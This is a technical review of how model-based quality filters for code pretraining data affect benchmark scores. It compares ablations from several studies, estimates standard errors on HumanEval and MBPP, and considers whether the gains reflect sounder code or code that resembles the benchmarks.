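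This classifier learned to distinguish the chosen examples from random files, which weren't selected for being bad and many of which were presumably fine. Wei and colleagues tried four sets of training examples, including one based on grades for educational value, and picked the set that led to the best benchmark results. They used the filter only for continual pretraining, in which developers train an already pretrained model further with the same objective. Their model had already seen the low-scoring files when it trained on the whole corpus, so the filter only reduced how often it saw them.

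The designs differ most in how much they remove:

| Filter | Examples for training the scorer | Files kept |
|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | Files with ratings for educational value | Files with high predicted value |
| Stack-Edu | 500,000 fragments with grades from 0 to 5 | Grade 3 or higher, about 28% of tokens |
| Wei and colleagues | 300,000 good examples, plus random files | Highest scores in each language, about 3% of tokens |
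| *Seed-Coder* | 222,066 files with grades from 0 to 10 | All but roughly the lowest tenth |
| Tu and colleagues, quality scorer only | Files with grades from 0 to 10 | Grade 3 or higher, about 92% of Python files |

Tu and colleagues combine their quality scorer with a separate classifier that detects algorithms, which removes far more. Other developers use grades to sort files as well as to discard them. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* describes a scorer that sorts files into a medium band (2.5 to 6) and a high band (above 6).

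### What falls below a low threshold

A filter that removes only the lowest tenth mostly targets files that hardly count as programs. *daVinci-LLM*, which uses *Seed-Coder*'s criteria with GPT-OSS-120B as the annotator, removes files that score zero. The four conditions for a zero cover configuration files full of embedded data, data files that consist mainly of constants, code with minimal logic and generated code, but not programs that give wrong answers.

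Removing such files makes sense because a table of ten thousand numbers uses up training time and teaches a model little about programming. *Seed-Coder* also warns that the repetitive blocks in generated code can make a model's output rigid. But the rule against code with little logic could also remove the short files of library calls that *Seed-Coder* elsewhere describes as potentially valuable.

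A second example in *Seed-Coder* is a script for an LED display. It contains a long block of zeros and other numbers that looks meaningless, but replacing the zeros and commas with spaces reveals a picture. *Seed-Coder* presents the script as hard for people to judge. If most of a file looked like this block, the annotator's instructions would require a score of zero, although the display might work perfectly.

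With a higher threshold, the filter also discards some ordinary programs. Stack-Edu discarded 72 per cent of its starting tokens, and it is implausible that so much of the code was broken. At that threshold, whether a file is kept depends on which qualities raise its grade from 2 to 3, and the annotator's taste matters much more than it does for a filter that removes data files.

### A tidy function with the wrong conditions

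The temperature function from *Seed-Coder*, which appeared in the first section, shows how a faulty program can get a good grade. Its description lists a message for each range of temperatures, starting with "Freezing" for anything below zero. The code for that message is:

```python
if temp < 0 and temp > 1:
    print("Freezing")
```

This condition is never true, so the function prints nothing at −5 degrees. It also prints nothing at exactly 0, a temperature the description omits too. According to the description, the function returns the message as a string, but it only prints messages and returns nothing. A program that tried to use the result would fail.

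This code is good by most of the fifteen criteria. It has a full description, consistent formatting, a short body and one clear purpose. It might lose points for its long series of similar conditions. None of the reasons for giving a zero applies. Only the criterion about logical errors counts clearly against it.

Suppose the annotator detects the impossible condition and lowers the grade from 8 to 5. Tu and colleagues found that about 92 per cent of Python files scored at least 3 with this prompt, so the lowest tenth of their corpus would end only slightly above 3. A filter that removed that tenth would keep the function, even though the annotator had detected the bug. A filter with a low threshold removes a faulty program only if the fault outweighs nearly everything else about the file in the annotator's grade.

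The scorer is another obstacle to detecting bugs because it produces a number directly, whereas the annotator writes an assessment before it gives a grade and can work through the conditions one by one. Deleting `and temp > 1` would repair the condition but barely change the text that the scorer receives. The problem is probably worse for Tu and colleagues, who compress up to 8,192 tokens into one embedding. They also limit the annotator's input to 8,000 characters, so a bug near the end of a long file can't affect the file's grade. They accurately describe what their scorer measures as "code presentation quality".

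Grades could plausibly be related to correctness even if the annotator never notices a bug, because programmers who write clear descriptions probably also test their code. The accuracy figures for *Seed-Coder* and Stack-Edu can't confirm this, because they measure agreement with the annotator. To test it, a developer would have to grade files with known bugs alongside similar files without them.

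Some developers check separately whether code works. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025), a report on the model Mify-Coder, describes a pipeline that combines quality scores with a parser and runs some of the code to see whether its behaviour is plausible. The temperature function would probably pass these checks too, since it parses and runs without an error message. To expose the bug, developers would need a test that checks for "Freezing" at −5 degrees.

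### Comments, names and layout

*Seed-Coder* contains evidence that graders favour neat presentation. Besides source files, ByteDance's developers graded code-related web pages from 0 to 10. Documentation sites and online shops consistently received high grades because of their standardised layout. Forums tended to receive lower grades, despite their valuable content, because discussions are less orderly. The developers therefore set different thresholds and sampling rates for each category of site. Without that correction, the filter would have removed too many forum pages, even though a model may learn more about bugs from a discussion of why a program fails than from a polished manual.

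For a later stage of training, the same developers deliberately strengthened the preference for documentation. They built another classifier to find especially good files and gave it difficult negative examples, which are files that resemble good ones but should be rejected. Some of these had high grades but no comments or function descriptions, so a sound program could become a negative example because it was undocumented.

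Fujii and colleagues treated comments in opposite ways in two of their filters. One prompts Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with ten questions based on Google's Python style guide, two of which reward helpful comments. One question covers error handling, but none covers whether the program gives the right result. The other filter, based on pylint, multiplies a file's score by one minus the share of its tokens that are comments. This penalty was meant for files that are mostly text, but if one token in ten is a comment, a score of 7.5 drops to 6.75, below the threshold of 7.0.

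A small experiment measured the effect of presentation more directly. In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation*, Simões and Venson (2025) had nine language models grade the readability of twelve Java classes from 0 to 100, then grade them again with the comments removed. The grade fell in 38 of the 108 combinations of model and class, rose in nine and stayed the same in the rest. The two classes with the most documentation had received the highest grades in the original test.

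Names affected the grades more than comments did. When Simões and Venson replaced the names of variables and methods with words such as "potato" and "parsley", almost every grade fell. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's grade for one class fell by 78 per cent. Lower grades were reasonable because the question was about readability, but the programs still did the same thing. A filter based on such grades could discard a correct program with bad names and keep a faulty one with good names.

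Models also differ in how much they reward comments, and removing them hardly changed DeepSeek V3's grades. *Seed-Coder* used an earlier DeepSeek model as its annotator, which Simões and Venson didn't test, so comments may have affected its grades less than the general pattern suggests. But *Seed-Coder*'s prompt explicitly instructs the annotator to look for comments.

### Can language models recognise wrong programs?

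Presentation affects grades even when a model has to judge only correctness. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected solutions to beginners' programming contests in five languages, half of them correct and half wrong. They removed all the original comments, gave several models the task description and one solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. Then they repeated the test with superficial changes that didn't affect what the programs did. For Python, GPT-4o's verdicts were right in the following percentages of cases:

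| Change to the program | Correct programs | Wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 63.1 |
| A comment reading "correct code" | 92.2 | 51.0 |
| A comment suggesting that the author is a beginner | 79.6 | 71.0 |
| Comments describing a different task | 60.5 | 82.5 |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 87.3 | 55.4 |

GPT-4o accepted more than a third of the wrong programs unchanged, and almost half with the words "correct code" added. Superficial changes also affected the other models, some more strongly than GPT-4o. Gemini 2.0 Flash became more lenient as programs grew longer. Adding eight unused functions to each program reduced the share of wrong ones it recognised from 64 to 47 per cent. Asking the model to write test cases first made it less sensitive to some of the changes but more likely to reject correct programs.

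The result for variable names suggests that models don't always prefer readable code. Random names made GPT-4o more likely to accept a program, whereas confusing names lowered the grades in the study by Simões and Venson. These results don't contradict each other, because the first study asked about correctness and the second about readability. Together they suggest that a grade for one quality may not reflect the other.

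Annotating a pretraining corpus is harder than the models' task in this experiment. Moon and colleagues supplied a description of what each program should do, but a file from a public repository may have no description or an outdated one. Without information about a function's purpose, a model can identify a condition that is never true, but it can't determine whether a tax rate is wrong.

The models that Moon and colleagues tested are now old, and newer ones find far more bugs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) summarises a test of twelve current models on pairs of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a language for designing digital circuits. All but one missed at most 3.5 per cent of the buggy modules, but they also rejected between 2 and 59 per cent of the correct ones.

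If reviews of ordinary source files were equally accurate, a large model told to look for bugs could catch most of them. The share of sound files among those discarded would then depend largely on how often the model raised false alarms. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 files contain a serious bug, and that the model catches 97 per cent of these but also rejects 20 per cent of the sound files. It would reject about 48 faulty files and 190 sound ones, so four out of five discarded files would be fine. If it rejected only 2 per cent of the sound files, or 19 of them, most of the discarded files would be faulty. In either case, developers who couldn't afford to run the large model on the whole corpus would still need a small scorer that could tell faulty files from sound ones.

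## Do models trained on highly graded code solve more programming problems?

A filter that misses most bugs could still lead to a better model. The usual test is an ablation, an experiment that changes only the filter and compares the resulting models' pass@1. Comparing finished models from different developers can't replace an ablation, because those models also differ in size, training time and data. As He and colleagues note, results for a complete pipeline don't isolate every choice about the data mixture.

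### phi-1 and educational value

*Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced phi-1, a model with 1.3 billion parameters that solved 50.6 per cent of HumanEval problems. StarCoder, with 15.5 billion parameters and far more training data, solved 33.6 per cent. But much of phi-1's score came from synthetic data. GPT-3.5 generated about a billion tokens of Python textbooks and exercises for it, and the model scored only 29 per cent before the final training on the exercises.

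The experiment that isolates the filter used smaller models, with 350 million parameters. The starting corpus held 35 billion tokens of Python files and material from the programming forum Stack Overflow. GPT-4 graded about 100,000 samples for educational value, and a classifier trained on these grades selected about 6 billion tokens, or 17 per cent of the corpus.

The model trained on unfiltered data levelled off at 12.19 per cent on HumanEval (20 of the 164 problems), even after 96,000 training steps, or about 200 billion tokens. The model trained on filtered data reached 17.68 per cent (29 problems) after 36,000 steps, which is about 75 billion tokens if the batch size was the same. Adding the synthetic textbooks to the filtered data raised the total to 33 problems.

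The unfiltered model had the advantage of training on more tokens, but the filtered model was trained on each file about twelve times, compared with six for the unfiltered one. The result is impressive for such a small model, but it may have little to do with faults in the discarded code. Gunasekar and colleagues had four complaints about ordinary public code: many files depend on other files, many do no meaningful computation, algorithms are often buried in complex or poorly documented functions, and some topics are overrepresented. None of these complaints is that the code is wrong. Their example of low educational value, taken from a plugin for the Neovim editor, assigns starting values to a long list of attributes and has no obvious errors.

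### Pruning files that resemble broken code

Yang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding Data Quality via Synthetic Corruptions*, came closer to filtering for faults. They deliberately damaged Python files and used a pretrained model to compute embeddings, the numerical summaries described in the previous section, for each file before and after the damage. They sorted the original embeddings into 100 clusters of similar files and found that damaged files tended to move to smaller clusters or further from the centre of a cluster. Their method, SCIP, therefore removes files from small clusters and files far from any centre, on the assumption that they resemble broken code.

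How far a file moved depended on the kind of damage:

| Damage | Files that moved to another cluster |
|---|---|
| Removing closing brackets | 77% |
| Renaming variables in some places only | 89% |
| Shifting array indices by one | 23% |
| Reversing conditions, such as `==` to `!=` | 2% |

The first kind of damage stops a file from parsing, and the second usually makes it crash. The other two kinds leave a program that may run but gives wrong answers, and they often barely changed the embedding. Some files may have contained few conditions to reverse, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. SCIP is therefore much better suited to finding files that a syntax check would also catch than to finding files with faulty logic. The two files that Yang and colleagues show as furthest from their cluster centres contain many meaningless symbols.

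For the training experiment, they started from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and trained it for 56,000 steps, or about 67 billion tokens, on a Python corpus of 20.4 billion tokens. Each pruned version of the corpus had lost 20 per cent of its files. The scores were as follows:

| Files removed | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 33.4 |
| Random 20% | 24.0 | 31.9 |
| 20% from the smallest clusters | 23.2 | 35.0 |
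| 20% furthest from the centres | 26.8 | 30.8 |
| About 16% from small clusters and 4% far from the centres | 28.0 | 33.0 |

The combined filter raised the HumanEval score by 3 points, from 41 solved problems to 46, and slightly lowered the MBPP score. Each criterion alone raised one score and lowered the other, so it is hard to call the removed files simply bad, although Yang and colleagues formally define low-quality data as data whose removal raises the test score.

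They chose the ratio of 16 to 4 after comparing six mixtures on the same two benchmarks. With a ratio of 14 to 6, the HumanEval score was only 23.8 per cent. Swapping about 2 per cent of the files thus changed the result by seven problems, more than the five gained by filtering over no pruning. Those few files are unlikely to have mattered so much, so at least part of the difference is probably due to chance.

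### How much could be chance?

HumanEval's 164 problems are a small sample of all the short problems that its makers could have written. If a model solves a share p of n problems, the standard error of its score is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For p = 0.25 and n = 164, the standard error is √(0.1875 / 164) = 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points. For p = 0.28, it is 3.5 points. If the two models had attempted separate sets of problems, the standard error of their difference would be √(3.4² + 3.5²), or 4.9 points. Researchers usually want a gain of about two standard errors before they rule out chance, and SCIP's gain of 3 points is less than one.

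This calculation is too pessimistic, because both models attempt the same problems and tend to fail on the same hard ones. Only the problems on which they disagree affect the comparison. If the filtered model alone solves a problems and the unfiltered model alone solves b, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( a + b − (a − b)²/n ) / n

Suppose pruning let the model solve 15 new problems but made it fail 10 that it had previously solved. The net gain would be five problems, or 3 points, and the standard error would also be 3 points. A net gain of five would exceed two standard errors only if the pruned model solved five new problems and lost none. By the same formula, phi-1's gain of nine problems would reach two standard errors only if about 20 problems or fewer were solved by one model but not the other. None of the studies in this section reports this number.

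Neither formula accounts for the randomness of training. Two models trained on the same files in a different order will usually get somewhat different scores. An experimenter has to repeat the whole training run to measure this variation.

Testing conditions can also have a large effect on scores. Wei and colleagues found that two small Qwen models lost more than 15 points depending on whether the prompt ended with a line break. This is a good reason not to compare a filtered model from one paper with an unfiltered model from another.

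### A comparison with random files

Wei and colleagues also ran one of the better-controlled ablations. They started with a 1.3-billion-parameter model already trained on 500 billion tokens of code, and trained copies of it on another 10 billion tokens from the same corpus, selected either at random or by one of four graders. They kept the proportions of programming languages the same for each grader. The models made one attempt at each of HumanEval's 164 problems and at each of 378 problems from MBPP.

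| Choice of the extra 10 billion tokens | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 17.1 | 33.9 |
| Random files | 15.9 | 30.7 |
| Highest grades for educational value | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| Most like synthetic code files | 19.5 | 33.9 |
| Most like educational files and instruction data | 21.3 | 37.3 |
| Most like synthetic code files and instruction data | 22.0 | 40.2 |

"Instruction data" here means programming requests with answers. The random selection is a useful control because the extra training alone lowered both scores. Comparing only with the original model would have understated the benefit of choosing good files.

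Training on the best grader's selection raised the MBPP score by 9.5 points, or 36 problems, over training on a random selection. That gain is 2.7 standard errors even by the more conservative formula. Choosing the best of four graders inflates the gain somewhat, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it. On HumanEval the gain was 6.1 points, with a standard error of 4.3.

The model trained on files picked by the educational-value grader, the one most like phi-1's, did less well. It scored 3.6 points higher on HumanEval and 2.9 points lower on MBPP than a model trained on random files, and both differences are within one standard error. Training on highly graded files therefore did not always produce a better model, and the results depended heavily on the definition of quality used to train the grader.

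Settings unrelated to the data also affected the scores. When Wei and colleagues kept the best grader's selection and changed only the learning rate schedule, which controls how strongly each training step changes the model, scores ranged from 18.3 to 22.0 per cent on HumanEval and from 37.0 to 40.2 per cent on MBPP. The HumanEval range is as large as the gap between the educational and random selections. On MBPP, even the model trained with the worst schedule scored well above the one trained on random files.

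### Seed-Coder's training curves

*Seed-Coder* compares training data that passed only minimal rules with data that also passed its model-based filter. It plots benchmark scores for each version as pretraining progresses, and presents the plot as a glimpse of how effective the filter is.

Curves are better evidence than a single final score, because a lead that persists throughout training is less likely to be luck. These curves support the view that the filter helps, but the accompanying text gives no exact scores, so readers can't calculate by how much. It also doesn't specify the size of the models compared. The released models did well on many benchmarks, but that can't be credited to the filter alone, because their training also included commits, web pages and a later stage with especially good files.

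### A syntax check, a linter and a large grader

Fujii and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of filters while building a Python dataset called SwallowCode. They started each experiment from Llama-3.1-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters, and continued its pretraining for about 50 billion tokens. Of these, 8 billion were Python code. The rest was ordinary text, most of it Japanese, because the team was developing models for Japanese and English. They changed only the Python files between experiments, keeping the other text, the token budget and the training settings the same. No model saw the same Python file twice.

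Fujii and colleagues avoided stronger starting models, such as the Qwen3 family. Those models already do so well on code that extra data brings only marginal gains, which would have made it hard to tell good datasets from bad ones. The effects they measured may therefore be larger than a developer would see when improving one of today's best models.

They applied three filters in succession. The syntax check and the linter, pylint, both familiar from the first section, removed 9.7 per cent of the files and then 34.3 per cent of the rest. Fujii and colleagues had switched off several of pylint's warnings, including those for missing descriptions, unconventional names and long lines, so this filter was less concerned with presentation than pylint normally is. Finally, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct graded the style of the remaining code, and they kept files with a grade of at least 6 out of 10. Their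 appendix gives the following scores at the end of training, together with those for the model-filtered dataset Stack-Edu:

| Python files in training | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 36.89 | 31.40 |
| After the syntax check | 37.87 | 31.10 |
| After the syntax check and linter | 39.45 | 33.17 |
| After the syntax check, linter and grading | 39.51 | 34.02 |
| Stack-Edu | 36.95 | 31.95 |

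Fujii and colleagues report that the syntax check improved scores on both HumanEval and HumanEval+, but at the end of training the HumanEval+ score was 0.3 points lower with the check than without it. The linter produced the largest gains, 1.6 points on HumanEval and 2.1 on HumanEval+. Grading by the large model added 0.06 points on HumanEval, which is a tenth of a problem, and 0.85 on HumanEval+.

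All of these gains are small compared with the noise. The difference between no filter and the first two filters is 2.6 points on HumanEval, with a standard error of 5.4 by the pessimistic formula. The true standard error is lower, partly because Fujii and colleagues seem to have averaged several attempts at each problem, since their scores don't correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 164. But averaging doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having so few problems.

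Scores from earlier in training make the linter's benefit more credible. Fujii and colleagues tested each model about every 10 billion tokens. The model trained on linted code was ahead of the unfiltered one at all five checkpoints on HumanEval, by an average of 3.0 points, and at four of the five on HumanEval+, by an average of 1.5. The large grader's advantage over the linter was less consistent. It averaged 0.5 points on HumanEval, where the graded model was behind at one checkpoint, and 1.1 on HumanEval+, where it was behind at two. Five checkpoints from one run are not independent experiments, because they share the same starting model, file order and test problems.

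Individual scores also fluctuated during training. On HumanEval+, the model trained on linted code rose from 28.1 to 32.1 per cent between the first two checkpoints, then fell to 31.3 at the third. The unfiltered model was ahead by 1.8 points at the first checkpoint, so stopping there would have made linting look harmful.

The experiment doesn't show how well the large grader would work on its own, because it graded only files that had already passed the linter. The two filters may overlap, since untidy code can fail both. The closest evidence on grading without a linter comes from Stack-Edu, which produced almost the same score as the unfiltered files. According to Fujii and colleagues, Stack-Edu's developers had reported that it led to higher HumanEval scores than unfiltered data. The new comparison doesn't quite contradict them, because the unfiltered files came from a different selection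 of the same code collection, and the model saw only 8 billion tokens of either. Still, it suggests that the benefit of Stack-Edu's grades is not robust.

The syntax check and the linter ran on ordinary processors and used negligible compute compared with the large grader, which used as much as twelve training runs of 1,580 GPU-hours each. Fujii and colleagues decided that the gain didn't justify that much compute and rewrote the files instead.

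### Half a trillion tokens

*daVinci-LLM*, which describes the development of a 3-billion-parameter model, reports the ablation with the largest token budget. It compares training for 500 billion tokens on each of two datasets, with the amount of data and training compute held constant. The code in one dataset had passed only rule-based filters. The other dataset also excluded files that scored zero by *Seed-Coder*'s criteria.

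| Benchmark | Rules only | Model-based filter |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.43 | 54.70 |
| EvalPlus | 48.58 | 48.39 |
| MBPP | 42.40 | 45.80 |
| Average of the three | 48.47 | 49.63 |

The gain on HumanEval is less than half a problem, and the score on the stricter EvalPlus tests fell slightly. Almost all of the improvement in the average comes from MBPP. MBPP's usual test set has 500 problems, so the gain of 3.4 points is 17 problems. The standard error is 3.1 points by the pessimistic formula. The gain would reach two standard errors if the two models' results differed on about 70 problems or fewer, which is possible but not certain.

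*daVinci-LLM* calls the gains modest but consistent. It suggests that clear examples help a model more with basic programming than with harder problems, which would explain why the simpler benchmark improved most. Chance could also explain that difference. Averages for general knowledge and for science rose by about 0.1 points each, so the filter did not visibly harm performance outside programming.

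The models in this comparison had probably trained on a lot of other data first. The rules-only version averaged 46.66 across all 19 benchmarks, while the main daVinci model averaged only 39.58 after its first 6 trillion tokens. A model trained from scratch on 500 billion tokens would be unlikely to score higher than that. If the models did have that earlier training, the experiment measured the effect of better files late in training and can't show what would happen if a developer filtered the code from the start.

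### Were the gains repeated?

In this group, only Yang and colleagues report repeating a run, and they repeated only the random baseline, averaging its score over three random selections of files. They don't report the spread of the three results, and they give a single score each for their own filter and the unpruned corpus. Fujii and colleagues list 15 experiments at 1,580 GPU-hours each and a total of 23,700 GPU-hours, which is one run per experiment. Gunasekar and colleagues, Wei and colleagues and *daVinci-LLM* give one score for each dataset, with no estimate of how much it would vary between training runs.

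The table below compares the main gains with the standard error from the pessimistic formula. Both columns are in percentage points.

| Comparison | Benchmark | Gain | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunasekar and colleagues, filter against none | HumanEval | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| Yang and colleagues, combined filter against none | HumanEval | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Yang and colleagues, combined filter against none | MBPP | −0.4 | 3.2 |
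| Wei and colleagues, best grader against random files | HumanEval | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| Wei and colleagues, best grader against random files | MBPP | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Fujii and colleagues, syntax check and linter against none | HumanEval | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| Fujii and colleagues, large grader added to linter | HumanEval | 0.1 | 5.4 |
| *daVinci-LLM*, model-based filter against rules | HumanEval | 0.3 | 5.5 |
| *daVinci-LLM*, model-based filter against rules | MBPP | 3.4 | 3.1 |

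Only one gain exceeds two standard errors, but every HumanEval comparison in the table favours the filter. That would be unlikely if filters had no effect and researchers published every result. However, developers mostly publish filters they decided to keep, and two of these teams used benchmark scores to choose the best of several versions. Researchers do publish some unsuccessful filters. Yang and colleagues also tested three earlier methods of pruning by embeddings, and all three led to lower HumanEval scores than training on the unpruned corpus.

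The larger gains come from studies that used small models and strict filters and compared the filtered files with random or unfiltered ones. The smallest gains come from studies that used models with 3 or 8 billion parameters and compared against files already cleaned by rules or a linter. Model size, filter strictness or the choice of comparison files could explain the difference, and no study here varies them one at a time. The last two studies are more relevant to a developer who already uses good rules, and they give little reason to expect that adding a model-based filter would gain more than a point or two on HumanEval.

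A larger benchmark would answer the question with less compute than a larger model. If two models disagree on 12 per cent of problems, a benchmark needs about 1,200 problems for a gain of 2 points to reach two standard errors, seven times as many as HumanEval has. BigCodeBench, a set of more practical programming tasks, comes close with 1,140. Wei and colleagues tested their model on it before and after training on 50 billion tokens of highly graded code, and the score rose from 10.3 to 12.3 per cent. But they didn't train a matching model on 50 billion random tokens, so the extra training and the choice of files could both have contributed to the gain.

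## Do the gains come from sounder code or from code that resembles the tests?

A filter can raise pass@1 without removing any bugs. HumanEval and MBPP consist of short problems, and a model can solve nearly all of them with one function that needs no other file, database or network connection. Most public code isn't this short and self-contained. If a filter raises the share of code that is, the model gets more practice at the tested task, and its score may rise even if the remaining files contain as many bugs as before.

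Suppose a corpus contains a student's sorting exercises, one of them wrong, and a sound module that handles payments for a web shop. The exercises would probably prepare a model better for HumanEval. Filtering that keeps the exercises over the module makes the corpus more like the test and slightly less sound. Gunasekar and colleagues criticized public code for, among other things, depending on other files. Their criticisms describe how ordinary code differs from a HumanEval problem at least as well as they describe poor code.

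Both explanations could be partly true. Gains from sounder code should carry over to other kinds of programming, whereas gains from code that resembles the tests should shrink, or turn into losses, as the work becomes less like the benchmark.

### Graders that recognise benchmark solutions

To measure resemblance directly, Wei and colleagues had each of their graders score a mixture of benchmark solutions and random files from the corpus, then calculated how often a solution scored higher than a random file. Random scoring would put the solution higher half the time. Graders that ranked solutions above random files more often almost always led to models with higher pass@1 on the same benchmark. Wei and colleagues concluded that data quality depends mainly on how well the data matches the tasks a model will later perform.

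This is a correlation across only four graders, and benchmark solutions are also correct and tidy, so a grader that favoured good code would rank them highly too. The graders' training examples provide stronger evidence. When Wei and colleagues added 80,000 programming requests with answers to a set of synthetic code files, the resulting model solved 24 more of the 378 MBPP problems and four more on HumanEval. The added examples have the same form as benchmark problems, a request followed by an answer, but nobody checked whether they were more correct than the synthetic files.

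Work on ordinary text suggests that resemblance isn't the whole explanation. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) examines classifiers that learn to tell a small high-quality set from a large low-quality one, much as three of Wei and colleagues' graders do. Filtering with such a classifier improved benchmark scores, but not because the selected text was closer to the high-quality set. In some cases, training on the filtered text worked better than training on the high-quality set, even when that set was large enough to train on. The filter mostly favoured documents far from the bulk of the low-quality ones. If code filters work the same way, part of their benefit comes from removing code typical of the low-quality set, which need not be faulty.

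### Selecting algorithms instead of quality

*UltraData-Code* provides the most direct comparison of the two explanations for code. Tu and colleagues built one filter for quality and another for algorithms. The quality scorer, described earlier, uses *Seed-Coder*'s prompt. The algorithm classifier identifies files with explicit computation or problem-solving logic that a reader can follow without opening other files.

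Tu and colleagues had a language model assign each of 50,000 Python files one of seven roles, such as web service, test or configuration. The instructions defined the algorithm role as code that solves abstract problems without real-world input or output, typically competitive programming. Files that read other files, connect to a database or use a framework don't qualify. A classifier then extended the labels to the whole pool and gave this role to only 3.7 per cent of the Python files. Those files held 1.68 per cent of the tokens, so on average they were less than half as long as a typical file in the pool.

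Because such files are rare, Tu and colleagues also counted a file in another role as a positive example if it matched certain patterns, such as particular functions, libraries or control flow. This nearly doubled the number of positive examples. They then trained a small neural network to score each file's relevance from its embedding and its path in the repository. The full selector keeps a Python file if its relevance score is at least 0.85, its quality grade is at least 3 and its role isn't "exclude", a category for generated, empty or otherwise unsuitable files.

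Tu and colleagues started each experiment with the same model, which had about 1 billion parameters and had already been trained on 1.3 trillion tokens. They then trained it on another 10 billion tokens of Python. The starting pool had already gone through the rules and deduplication described in the first section. The EvalPlus average in the table is the mean of four scores, for HumanEval, MBPP and their stricter versions.

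| Python files in training | HumanEval | MBPP | EvalPlus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool without model-based selection | 18.29 | 36.51 | 25.22 |
| Quality threshold only | 18.29 | 34.13 | 24.03 |
| Relevance only | 31.10 | 48.68 | 37.14 |
| Relevance and quality | 30.49 | 48.68 | 36.79 |
| Relevance, without "exclude" files | 32.93 | 48.41 | 38.30 |
| Full selector | 43.29 | 49.21 | 43.13 |

Selecting for relevance alone raised the average by almost 12 points. The model solved 21 more problems on HumanEval and 46 more on MBPP, and both gains exceed two standard errors by the pessimistic formula from the previous section. The classifier was not instructed to look for bugs, clear names or helpful comments, so a filter can produce a larger gain than most of the quality filters in that section without assessing quality.

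The quality threshold alone seems to have had no effect, but it excluded few files. In the Python pool, 92.26 per cent of the files already had a grade of at least 3, so the two models in the first two rows trained on samples from nearly the same files. They solved the same number of HumanEval problems, and the model with the quality threshold solved nine fewer MBPP problems. That difference more likely reflects variation between similar runs than harm from quality filtering.

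The filters being compared also differ in strictness. The full selector, which relied mainly on relevance, kept about 13 per cent of the Python files. A fair comparison of quality with relevance would keep the same share of files by each score, for example the 13 per cent with the highest quality grades. Tu and colleagues didn't run that experiment, so they show that relevance matters a great deal, but not that a strict quality filter would fail.

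The last row of the table is harder to explain. Adding the quality threshold to relevance alone lowered the HumanEval score by one problem, but adding it after removing the "exclude" files raised the score by 17. Tu and colleagues conclude that the two conditions work best together. Yet the threshold can't have removed many files that were both relevant and suitable for training, unless low grades were unusually common among them. MBPP scores barely changed. With one reported score per setting, some of the HumanEval gain may be due to chance in training, so the gain from relevance alone is the safer figure.

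### Stricter quality filters from other sources

Two datasets in the same study come from stricter quality filters. One is the Python part of Stack-Edu, whose developers kept code with educational value. The other is Swallow-v2-high, a Python dataset for which Fujii and colleagues used *Seed-Coder*'s quality prompt. Tu and colleagues trained their model on 10 billion tokens of each, and also on Python from The Stack v3 before and after applying their own selector to it:

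| Python files in training | HumanEval | MBPP | EvalPlus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack v3, no selector | 18.90 | 43.92 | 28.99 |
| Swallow-v2-high | 23.78 | 42.33 | 30.49 |
| Stack-Edu | 25.00 | 51.85 | 34.67 |
| The Stack v3, with the full selector | 37.80 | 52.12 | 41.87 |

Both quality-selected datasets led to higher averages than Tu and colleagues' own pool, which scored 25.22, so the weak quality threshold doesn't show that selecting for quality is useless. But these datasets come from different source corpora, and the source alone affects the score. Without the selector, Python from The Stack v3 scored almost 4 points higher than Tu and colleagues' pool. Swallow-v2-high scored only 1.5 points higher than that unselected Stack v3 Python. Some of its score may also come from rewriting, since Tu and colleagues list it with selected code but elsewhere describe it as a synthetic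 baseline.

Stack-Edu's 34.67 is more impressive, and close to the 37.14 for relevance alone, but it doesn't favour either explanation because code that teaches programming often consists of short, complete exercises. Fujii and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no difference between Stack-Edu and unfiltered files. They used a larger model and mixed the code with a lot of ordinary text, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

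The model trained with Stack-Edu solved ten more MBPP problems than the model trained on files the full selector chose from Tu and colleagues' own pool, but 30 fewer HumanEval problems. The selector's higher average therefore comes entirely from HumanEval and its stricter version. If one set of files were better overall, we would expect the model trained with it to do at least as well as the other on both benchmarks, since both consist of short Python problems.

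Tu and colleagues' selector also worked on a second corpus, The Stack v3, where it raised the average by 12.9 points, compared with 17.9 for their own pool. In an experiment with 11 programming languages, the gain in the EvalPlus average grew from 7.8 points after 10 billion tokens to 20.0 after 100 billion. Luck in a single run is unlikely to explain all these results. Adding synthetic exercises raised the scores further.

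Copied test questions are also unlikely to account for most of the gain. Tu and colleagues checked every training set for runs of 13 consecutive tokens that also appear in the benchmarks, and removed benchmark names from the file paths that the relevance classifier used. An exact-match check can still miss a solution to the same problem with different variable names. For example, HumanEval's task of finding the common elements of two lists is a standard exercise that many programmers have probably solved independently. Training on their solutions prepares a model for that question, though it isn't cheating in the usual sense.

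The multilingual results come from EvalPlus and from MultiPL-E, which translates HumanEval and MBPP into other programming languages. The experiments cover many languages but essentially two collections of problems, so they can't show whether a model trained on algorithms also gets better at tasks such as adding a feature to a web application.

### Measuring whether a file helps

Instead of judging a file by its contents, a developer can train a model on it and see whether the model improves. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* does this for individual files. The influence score of a file x is

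I(x) = L(D | M) − L(D | A(M, x))

where M is the current model, D is a set of problems from the chosen task with reference solutions, and L is the model's loss on D, which is low if it predicts the solutions well. A(M, x) is the model after a single training step on x. If the loss falls from 0.800 to 0.799, the file has an influence score of 0.001 and has helped slightly. A negative score means that the training step made the model worse at the task.

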